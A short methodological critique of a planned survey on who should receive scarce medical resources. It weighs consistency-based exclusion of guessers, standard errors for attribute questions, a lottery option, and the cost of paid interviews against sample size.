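Two repeated questions per person are too few to decide whom to exclude. If 100 of 1,000 people guess, and the other 900 match their earlier answers 80% of the time, about 25 of the guessers will contradict themselves on both repeats, but so will 36 of the others. Excluding everyone who contradicts themselves twice would therefore remove more people with opinions than guessers, and would keep three-quarters of the guessers.

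With six attributes, each question about whether an attribute should count gets about 333 answers. The standard error is then at most 2.7 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a consensus from an even split. If people choose the lottery as often as they flipped the coin in the earlier kidney survey, 2,100 of the 14,000 new comparisons will have no chosen patient. The lottery answers will still show which cases people would rather leave to chance.

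This plan can't detect changes over time. For the same number of answers, the designer could survey 900 people and ask 100 of them the same questions again a week later.

Interviews would also take money from the main survey. Participants in the kidney interviews received at least $20 each, compared with $2.50 in the hospital-bed survey, so payments for 20 interviews would cost at least as much as payments for 160 survey respondents. Cutting the sample from 1,000 to 840 would raise the standard errors by about 9%. The interviews should come first, while the designer can still rewrite a question that people misunderstand or add a missing attribute.
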